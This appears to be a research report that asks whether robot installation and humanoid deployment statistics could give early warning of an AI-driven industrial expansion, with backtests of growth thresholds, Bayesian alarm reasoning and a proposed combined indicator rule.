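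Even a reliable 96% success rate may be too low for a factory. The BMW robots averaged about 240 cycles in a 10-hour shift. At a 4% failure rate, somebody would have had to deal with almost ten failures a shift, compared with two or three at Figure's 99% target. A robot that notices its own mistakes and tries again would need less help, but DeepMind hasn't said how the Apollo robots recovered from failures.

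Success on one task is also weak evidence of success on others. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists a 92% success rate for DeepMind's previous model at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36% at screwing one in. The same robot picked things up from a shelf 76% of the time and from the floor 46%. A factory can choose a pilot task that suits the robot, so a robot that does well in a pilot may still fail at most other jobs in the building.

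Chinese car plants also use humanoids, including some from UBTech. UBTech's sales are growing, but sales figures don't measure how fast the robots work or how often people have to intervene. Car plants probably don't have many humanoids either. The IFR told Reuters that carmakers' pilots involve single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of them, and even fifty plants with 20 each would have only 1,000 in total.

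### Amazon's million robots

Amazon has the largest fleet of mobile robots. It announced in June 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, according to Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025). Most of these non-humanoid robots travel on wheels, and many carry shelves of goods to workers so that the workers don't have to walk to them. The million may include robots that Amazon has since retired.

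Amazon also builds robots for its own warehouses. The Boston Globe's *Amazon’s newest robot, made in Massachusetts, gains a sense of touch* reports that the company had made more than 750,000 at two sites in Massachusetts. That total is more than six times the number of transport and logistics robots that suppliers in the IFR's sample sold in 2025.

Amazon doesn't need humanoids for this work because it can design the warehouse around the robots. Flat floors, standard shelves and separate traffic areas remove most of the difficulty. Picking individual items off crowded shelves is harder. Vulcan, an Amazon robot with a sense of touch, can do some of that. When The Boston Globe wrote about Vulcan, Amazon had installed it at only two sites but planned to deploy thousands of the robots.

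Companies can also stop using a robot soon after announcing it. In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). According to a February 2026 update to the announcement, Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations, though it still uses the underlying technology.

### Worker equivalents

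To compare deployments like these, it helps to convert robots into worker equivalents, the number of full-time people who would do the same amount of work:

worker equivalents = robots × share in productive use × hours relative to one worker × relative speed × share of work done without human help

For example, a fleet of ten robots might have eight in use, each working twice a person's hours at half a person's speed. If people do a quarter of the robots' work for them, the fleet supplies 10 × 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 6 worker equivalents.

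The next table applies the formula to humanoids shipped in 2026. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of them.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped in 2026 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Share in productive use | 10% | 40% |
| Hours relative to one worker | 0.4 | 2 |
| Speed relative to a person | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share of work done without help | 50% | 90% |
| Worker equivalents | 500 | about 35,000 |

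The shipment figures are close to the forecasts from Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global. The low figure for the share in productive use is Interact Analysis' estimate for 2025. The high figure is roughly the share bought for factories, warehouses and reception desks in the first half of 2026, on the generous assumption that all those robots do useful work. The low figures for hours and speed are close to the BMW results. The high figures are for a robot that works two shifts at nearly human speed, which would be much better than any of the humanoid pilots described above.

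The IFR's density figures imply that the world has about 330 million factory workers, so even the high estimate of 35,000 worker equivalents would add only about one for every 10,000 workers. The IFR expects factories to install 655,000 industrial robots in 2026. If each did the work of just one person, they would add almost 19 times as much labour as the high estimate for humanoids.

The width of the range matters more for early warning than either end of it. The high estimate is about 70 times the low one, but the number of robots assumed in each differs by only a fifth. If better AI moved the other inputs from their low to their high values, the same robots would do nearly 60 times as much work, an increase of almost six doublings that would not appear in the shipment count.

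### More work from the same robots

Better software is therefore the main way for physical automation to speed up without showing up in the robot count. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes a modest example called DeepFleet, a model trained on millions of hours of warehouse data to predict traffic among Amazon's robots. Amazon expected it to improve the fleet's travel times by 10%, mainly by reducing congestion, according to The Robot Report. If the robots did nothing but travel, that would be like adding 100,000 machines, nearly a year's worth of the transport robots in the IFR's sample. The real benefit is smaller because the robots also wait at workstations.

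Software can also let a robot do things it couldn't do before. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in DeepMind's tests, the new model raised the success rate for closing a toolbox lid from 0% to 93%, for taking down a hanging cup from 29% to 75%, and for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. It also worked 20% to 30% faster than its predecessor. A company that already owned suitable robots could get improvements like these by downloading new software.

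General-purpose models may spread such gains to hardware that nobody designed them for. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the company's GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was very good after five attempts. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) introduces a model that can operate unfamiliar two-armed robots without retraining, from $3 an hour. The company says a capable pair of arms costs as little as $2,000. At those prices, the software for a year of single-shift work would cost about three times as much as the arms. Both cases suggest that software could soon stop being specific to one kind of robot, although painting a picture isn't factory work.

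The small number of humanoids still limits how much work better software could add. If all the humanoids in Counterpoint's figures for 2025 and 2026, about 66,000, worked day and night at a person's pace, without breakdowns or help, they would do the work of fewer than 300,000 people, less than 0.1% of the world's factory workforce. Missing the gains from software could become a serious gap in the statistics later, when there are millions of humanoids.

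### Could software transform 5 million industrial robots?

The installed industrial robots are a much larger reserve, but most of them would be hard to upgrade. In an Amazon article, Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at the company, calls the typical robot "numb and dumb." He explains that when an industrial robot bumps into something unexpectedly, it either makes an emergency stop or smashes through, and often it has no sensor to detect the contact. Without such a sensor, an AI model couldn't react to the contact either. Adding cameras or force sensors would mean buying and fitting equipment at every workstation.

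Controllers are another obstacle. Many arms repeat a stored program, and older controllers weren't built to accept a stream of corrections from an outside computer, so the owner may need an extra interface from the manufacturer or a new controller. Owners who lose money whenever a line stops will also hesitate to put a new kind of software on a working robot.

Safety cages limit what the robots could do even with perfect control. A heavy arm can swing quickly because a fence keeps people away. To let it work among people, the owner would usually have to slow it down, add protective sensors and reassess the risks. The arm is also bolted to the floor and carries a tool for one job. A welding robot with a much better AI model would still have only a welding gun, and welding faster than the line delivers car bodies would not increase output.

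Software is more likely to help with switching between products, finding faults before a breakdown and picking up parts that aren't in a fixed position. If it let a fifth of the robots installed since 2021 each do 50% more work, the gain would equal the work of 280,000 new robots, or a little over 5% of the world's stock. If it doubled the output of every robot installed since 2021, a much more generous assumption, the gain would equal the work of about 2.8 million new robots, more than four years of installations at the current rate.

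The effect could therefore be anywhere from negligible to large. But a large jump would be hard to repeat, because a robot can't work more than 24 hours a day and its motors limit its speed. Once owners reached those limits, further growth would require more robots, which would show up in the count. Successful software would probably increase orders anyway, since a more capable robot is a better investment. For a year or two, though, owners might buy fewer robots because the ones they had could do more.

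### More robots without more work

The number of deployed robots can also rise without an increase in useful work. Many humanoids still depend on teleoperation, and the IFR's release on service robots attributes their slow adoption partly to the expense of training and maintaining them and partly to doubts that they pay for themselves, especially in factories. A company may still buy a few robots to learn about them or to impress visitors, and each one counts as much as a robot that works three shifts.

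Teleoperation can make a robot's net labour contribution negative. If one person steers one robot at half a person's speed, the company gets half a worker's output for a whole worker's time. This may still be worthwhile in a dangerous place, or to collect training data. If one person can look after ten robots that mostly work by themselves at the same speed, the robots would do the work of five people, for a net gain of four. A shift from one robot per operator to ten would be one of the clearest signs of progress, but it would not change the number of robots.

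Retired robots can also stay in the statistics. Figure began retiring all its Figure 02 robots after the BMW pilot, but the IFR's 12-year rule, if applied to humanoids, would keep them in the stock until the late 2030s. If makers replaced each generation every year or two, some of the growth in shipments would only replace discarded machines.

A count of autonomous working hours would avoid most of these errors. Unlike a sales figure, it would distinguish the Mercedes test from a production line that runs all year. Makers could calculate it without a new customer survey, because robots can record when they are moving, when a person takes control and when they stop with a fault. The count would still miss differences in speed, and a maker could inflate it by having robots repeat pointless movements.

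### Robots in laboratories

Laboratories use robots to move liquids, samples and trays. The IFR's release reports sales of 8,400 surgical robots in 2025, up 57%, but gives no separate figure for laboratory robots. Many would be hard to classify. A machine that only dispenses liquid is closer to dedicated equipment, while a general-purpose arm that loads samples may count as an industrial robot. DeepMind tested its new model on tasks that included pipetting, so the same humanoid might eventually work in a factory or a laboratory.

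Even a small number of laboratory robots could have a large effect on industrial growth. A few hundred of them, running experiments designed by an AI, might find a better battery material or a cheaper way to make magnets, which thousands of factories could then use. Counting worker equivalents instead of robots wouldn't capture this effect either, because worker equivalents measure how much labor the robots do, such as pipetting, rather than the value of what they help discover.

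## Testing robot counts as a warning

Robot counts would be more convincing as a warning if past changes in them had come before changes in outcomes such as productivity, employment or industrial output. Economists have mostly used the IFR's data to measure the effects of robots after factories install them. The two best-known studies found effects, but neither tested whether a rise in the count predicts anything.

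### Effects on productivity and jobs

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, estimated how much robots raised productivity in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Their 2015 discussion paper, *Robots at Work*, describes the method in detail. It treats each industry in each country, such as German carmaking, as one case and compares the change in robots per million hours worked with the change in output per hour over the whole period.

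This comparison could mislead, because a thriving industry might buy robots and also become more productive for unrelated reasons. Graetz and Michaels therefore made a second estimate. They listed the 1980 US occupations whose work robots could at least partly do by 2012, then calculated the share of each industry's hours worked by those occupations in 1980. Business conditions after 1993 can't have affected that share, but it strongly predicted which industries would add the most robots.

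Both methods showed that robots raised productivity. On average they added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth, out of total growth of 2% a year. Steam power gave Britain a similar yearly boost, but for about four times as long. The gains also shrank as industries added more robots, whereas a self-reinforcing expansion would need them to grow. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work*, found that the results depend heavily on which industries the sample includes, and argued for using only manufacturing and mining.

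In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied American commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries. Suppose carmakers add 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any. A zone where 10% of workers make cars has an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers, while a zone where 1% do has 0.2. To reduce the influence of purely American events, such as a dispute in one industry, they based the exposure on robot adoption in European countries.

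Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%. The zone lost about six jobs per robot. The national loss was smaller, about 3.3, because the rest of the country gained from cheaper goods.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also checked that the exposed zones had not already been doing worse between 1970 and 1990. That makes it more likely that robots caused the losses, but it doesn't show that anyone could have used robot counts to forecast them. Both studies rely mainly on changes over a decade or more, so it is hard to tell from them whether robots or productivity changed first in a given year. To test prediction, a researcher would forecast the next year's output with and without the robot data, using only the figures available at the time, and compare the errors.

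Other statistics would also be slow to confirm a robot boom, because the effects are small compared with the whole economy. American factories installed about 38,500 robots in 2025. Even if none of them replaced an older robot, the national estimate implies a loss of about 127,000 jobs. That is less than 0.1% of US employment, and an ordinary month's hiring could offset it.

Spending on robots is small too. The robots installed in 2018 were worth $16.5 billion, according to IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019). Complete systems, with software and other equipment, may cost about three times as much, but even that is less than 0.1% of world output. Müller adds that the share of companies using robots is "still rather small". Robot installations could therefore double without visibly changing national investment figures.

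### Cars, electronics and the business cycle

For many years, carmakers' purchases largely determined the pattern of robot installations. In 2012 carmakers bought about 40% of all industrial robots and electronics companies bought 21%. By 2024 their combined share had fallen to 47%, so the total still depends heavily on these two industries, but less than it did.

A single industry can drive changes in total robot orders, as the car industry did in North America in 2006 and 2007. *Robot sales off 36 percent in North America through September* (2007) reports that orders from the car industry fell 49% in the first nine months of 2006, while other orders fell only 3%. The next year, car-industry orders rose 43% and other orders rose less than 1%, according to *North American robot orders jump 24 per cent in 2007*. The 24% increase therefore came almost entirely from the car industry and did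 not reflect a general spread of automation.

In the 2008 financial crisis, robot sales began to fall after the economy did. The American recession began at the end of 2007, but IFR's *World Robotics 2009* (2009) describes strong worldwide sales in the first half of 2008. Orders fell sharply only in the last quarter, after the financial crash in September. Installations dropped from about 113,000 in 2008 to 60,000 in 2009.

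The recovery was just as cyclical. Installations reached 166,000 in 2011, and figures in IFR's *World Robotics 2013* (2013) show that cars and electronics accounted for nearly two thirds of the increase since 2009. Robots-Blog reported that in 2020 the IFR's president again expected robot demand to follow the economic recovery by a few months.

Installations have done no better at predicting recessions. They fell by more than 10% in 1998, 2001, 2002, 2006, 2009 and 2019. The United States had recessions in 2001, from the end of 2007 to 2009, and in 2020. The 1998 fall came during an expansion, and the 2002 and 2009 falls came after recessions had begun. Only the 2019 fall came in the year before a recession, and the COVID-19 pandemic caused that recession. Part of the 2001 fall probably occurred because Japan stopped counting most dedicated machines as robots that year.

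Orders have a better record, at least for predicting installations. *World Robotics 2003* (2004) reports that a survey of most of the largest robot makers found orders up 26% in the first half of 2003, after two years of falling sales. This suggested sales of more than 80,000 robots that year, although the survey's trend forecast was 73,400. The actual total was 81,476, according to *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), a release from UNECE, the UN body that then published the statistics with the IFR.

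The same survey was less accurate two years later. It found that orders in the first half of 2005 were up 36% in North America and down 1% in Asia. *World robotics 2006 executive summary* (2007) reports that sales for the full year rose 40% in the Americas and 45% in Asia. Some of the Asian increase came from better coverage of robots in electronics factories, so the orders may have been less misleading than they look. Robot orders can therefore predict installations several months ahead, but there is little sign that installations predict anything in the wider economy.

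### Three thresholds, 28 years

A backtest applies a rule to past data to see how it would have performed. The simplest rule for robots gives an alarm whenever annual installations grow faster than some threshold. Published figures are available to test this rule from 1998 to 2025. The test uses growth rates reported at the time where possible and rates calculated from totals otherwise. Every alarm was false, because none of those 28 years brought an industrial explosion.

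| Threshold | False alarms, compared with the previous year | False alarms, compared with the previous record | Chance of catching a real boom in its first year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11 | 8 | 39% |
| 25% | 5 | 3 | 23% |
| 40% | 1 | 0 | 4% |

The last column assumes that installations are steady until a boom starts and then double every year, and that the boom is equally likely to start on any day. A boom that starts late in the year barely changes that year's total. The 15% threshold would catch a boom in the year it starts if it began by late May, while the 40% threshold would do so only if it began in the first half of January. All three thresholds would catch the boom in the following year's total.

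In this example, comparing installations with the previous record instead of the previous year removes several false alarms with no drawback, because a rebound from a slump no longer looks like a takeoff. For instance, installations doubled in 2010 but were still below their 2005 level.

The growth rates in 1999, 2000 and 2014 were each within about a percentage point of a threshold, so small revisions could change the number of alarms. The five years that crossed the 25% threshold were well clear of it:

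| Year | Growth | Growth the next year | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 30% | −11% | Car and electronics investment, partly better coverage |
| 2010 | 100% | 38% | Rebound from the financial crisis |
| 2011 | 38% | −4% | Continued recovery in cars and electronics |
| 2017 | 30% | 6% | China, with strong demand from cars and electronics |
| 2021 | 31% | 5% | Rebound from the pandemic |

Growth slowed sharply after all five alarms, although it stayed above 25% after the 2010 alarm. In 2006, carmakers cut their robot purchases by 17% and electronics companies by 34%, while all other industries combined bought 25% more, according to Site Selection's *World Reports* (2008).

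The 2017 alarm would have been especially persuasive. IFR's *global industrial robot sales doubled over the past five years* reported record sales of 381,000 robots, and IFR's *Foreword WR 2018 Industrial Robots* (2018) forecast that annual sales would pass 600,000 in 2021. Installations did not reach that level until 2025. In a boom, an expert forecast can be wrong for the same reason as the alarm, so the two together are weaker evidence than they seem.

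The 2021 jump was partly due to the timing of purchases. Italian installations rose 65%, to 14,083, because companies were making delayed purchases and buying before a tax credit shrank in 2022. The IFR correctly expected the worldwide boom to fade the next year. A rule that required 25% growth two years in a row would have prevented the alarms of 2005, 2017 and 2021, but not the one in 2011. In a real boom, production would double again during the extra year of waiting.

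Japan had an earlier robot boom that the backtest does not cover. *World Robotics 2003* describes the mood there in the 1980s and early 1990s as unlimited optimism, with companies seeming to automate everything they could. Japan's stock of robots then fell every year from 1998 until 2003. Robots already help to assemble other robots in Japanese factories, which made 47% of the world's robots in 2019. This has never produced self-sustaining growth, because people still do much of the other work and demand still limits how many robots the factories make.

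### Flat installations while AI advanced

AI improved very quickly in 2023 and 2024, but the number of robots installed each year hardly changed. The two may be largely unrelated. Most industrial robots repeat stored motions, and weak demand from carmakers and electronics companies is enough to explain the plateau. This explanation fits the past well, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if AI made robots much more useful.

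A delay is also plausible. Jurkat and colleagues note that the robot accounts for only about a third of the cost of a working system, and the rest includes software, computers and other equipment. Müller says that a shortage of system integrators often holds back adoption. AI that could program a robot or plan a production line would ease that shortage, but companies would still need time to trust it, order equipment and rebuild their lines.

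In its latest outlook, the IFR says that AI, machine vision and easier programming are opening new uses for robots. This is weak evidence for a coming acceleration, because UNECE similarly predicted in 2005 that better controls, sensors and robot vision would promote sales, yet fewer robots were installed in 2008 than in 2005.

Third, AI may be increasing demand for a different kind of robot, the humanoid. But few humanoids do factory work yet, so their rapid growth is better evidence of investment in future automation than of current automation.

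Two years of flat installations are too few to show which explanation is right. If AI's effect is delayed, robot purchases should eventually rise in industries and small companies that have rarely used robots, in several countries at once, even when car and electronics investment is weak. Preliminary American figures for 2025 from the IFR weakly fit this pattern, with carmakers installing 1% fewer robots and food companies 30% more. But the increase in food was only about 700 robots, and purchases outside cars and electronics also jumped in 2006, long before modern AI. A delay is still a reasonable guess, but the installation figures so far provide little direct support for it.

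### How much to believe an alarm

Even a fairly accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds if the event it detects is rare. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is right from three numbers: how likely the event was beforehand, how often the alarm sounds when the event is happening, and how often it sounds when it isn't.

Suppose that, before seeing the latest annual figures, someone thinks there is a 5% chance that robot production was already doubling every year when the year began. If so, installations should have grown by well over 25%, but some robots may be missing from the count, so give the alarm a 90% chance of sounding. In the backtest, growth passed 25% in 5 of 28 ordinary years, or about 18%. Out of 1,000 such situations:

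| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion under way | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No expansion | 171 | 779 | 950 |
| Total | 216 | 784 | 1,000 |

The alarm sounds 216 times and is right 45 times, so the chance of an expansion after an alarm is 45 ÷ 216, or 21%. That is four times the starting probability and might justify an urgent investigation, but not acting as though the expansion were certain.

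The 5% starting probability and the 90% chance of the alarm sounding are assumptions, and the result depends on both. If the starting probability were 1%, an alarm would raise it only to about 5%. If captive use kept so many robots out of the counts that the alarm had only a 50% chance of sounding, an alarm would raise a starting probability of 5% to 13%.

The absence of an alarm would also be less reassuring in that case. It lowers the probability of an expansion from 5% to 0.6% if the chance of detection is 90%, but only to about 3% if the chance is 50%. A robot count that raises no alarm is therefore good evidence against an expansion only if the count would include most of the robots involved.

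### A combined rule

Requiring several kinds of evidence should reduce false alarms, provided that the same temporary cause doesn't affect them all. A workable rule could follow robots from parts to production to actual work:

| Series | What it measures | Assumed timing |
|---|---|---|
| Parts orders | Orders for strain-wave reducers and roller screws | 6 months before robot production |
| Robot output | Industrial robots and humanoids made, including those companies keep | At production |
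| Productive use | Robots that complete their first 500 hours of useful factory or warehouse work without a person steering them | 3 months after production |

A series counts as abnormal when its quarterly figure is at least 50% higher than in the same quarter of every earlier year. This threshold is above the current growth of Chinese robot output, about 32%, and well below a yearly doubling. Comparing with every earlier year excludes rebounds like the one in 2010.

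The rule gives an alert when parts orders and robot output have both been abnormal for two quarters in a row, and an alarm when all three series have been abnormal for three in a row. An alert would call for inspections and better data, while an alarm would justify costly measures that governments had prepared in advance.

Machine-tool orders would be a poor substitute for parts orders because they fluctuate too much. In 2002 they fell 36% in the United States, 32% in Japan and 20% in Germany, while robot sales in those countries fell 8%, 11% and 7%. Total hours worked by all robots would not work well in place of the third series, because the work of new robots would be hard to see among that of the millions already in use. A new robot working 40 hours a week would take about three months to complete 500 hours, and one used only for performances at trade fairs would never be counted.

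Companies and governments don't yet publish the third series, so only the alert could work today. By late 2026 it would not have gone off, because robot output in China, where most of the growth is, was rising too slowly.

### Three trial runs

In the first trial, robot production grows 10% a year. Neither level of the rule triggers, which is correct, so there is no lead time to measure. The rule would also not trigger if production grew 40% a year for a decade. A backstop could cover this case by giving an alert whenever annual production reached five times its level of five years earlier. At 40% annual growth, the alert would come after five years. Since 1998, installations have never grown fivefold in five years, even from the low point of 2009.

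The second trial is a speculative boom. Investors fund a rush of new robot makers, and production doubles every year from January 2027 until the money runs out at the end of 2028. Most of the robots end up in showrooms, storage or research centres. If each quarter's figures take two months to publish, there is a false alert at the end of February 2028.

The alarm never goes off, because few of the robots do 500 hours of useful work. Parts orders collapse in the summer of 2028, six months before production does, and the figures published in late November cancel the alert. By then the rule has caused nine months of unnecessary worry, but it also gives about a month's warning of the crash.

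A boom confined to humanoids would probably not trigger even the alert, because they are still such a small share of robot output.

In the third trial, production again doubles every year from January 2027, but this time the robots are put to use. The table compares the rule with the IFR's annual report, and also shows what would happen if production doubled every three months.

| Signal | Date, doubling every year | Production rate by then | Date, doubling every 3 months | Production rate by then |
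|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | End of February 2028 | 2.2 times the old rate | End of November 2027 | 13 times |
| Alarm | End of August 2028 | 3.2 times | End of May 2028 | 51 times |
| First abnormal IFR report | September 2028 | 3.2 times | September 2028 | over 100 times |

If the annual total doubled every year, its third doubling would be complete at the end of 2030. The alert would come 34 months before that and the alarm 28 months before. The alert would come about seven months before the annual IFR report, but the alarm would come less than a month before it. The alarm's main advantage over the report is better evidence, because it shows that the robots are working.

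Parts orders alone would have been abnormal for three quarters by the end of September 2027, and the figures would be public two months later. Waiting for the other two series would delay the warning by nine months, which is a lot, but parts orders alone can't distinguish AI-driven automation from the speculative boom, which would have produced exactly the same orders.

If production doubles every three months, the rule is too slow to be much use. Monthly data would help, but production would still grow several times over while officials checked whether the first figures were real.

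The rule could also give a false warning if production were growing for a different reason. In a war, governments might order millions of robots and immediately use them in weapons factories. All three series would rise and trigger the warning, even though production would collapse when the orders stopped. To rule this out, investigators would need to know who was paying for the robots and how many went to factories that make robots, parts and machine tools.

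Captive production could cause the opposite error. The IFR's figure for China in 2012 left out robots made by Chinese companies and the "Foxbots" made by the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. There were too few of these robots to matter much then, but their omission shows that a large manufacturer's robots can be missing from the world's main robot statistics. If a company made its own gears and reported neither its output nor its robots' working hours, the combined rule would miss its robots too.

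The rule's weakest point is that there has been no industrial explosion to calibrate it against. Since 1998, annual installations have never been 50% above their previous record, so the output condition would probably have raised no false alarms. But 28 years without a false alarm is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as about one a decade.

That uncertainty greatly affects how much anyone should trust an alarm. Suppose the starting probability is again 5% and the rule has a 70% chance of detecting a real expansion. An alarm then raises the probability to 79% if false alarms occur in 1% of ordinary years, but only to 27% if they occur in 10%. More years of ordinary data would gradually narrow the range for the false alarm rate, but they could never show whether the 70% detection rate is right.
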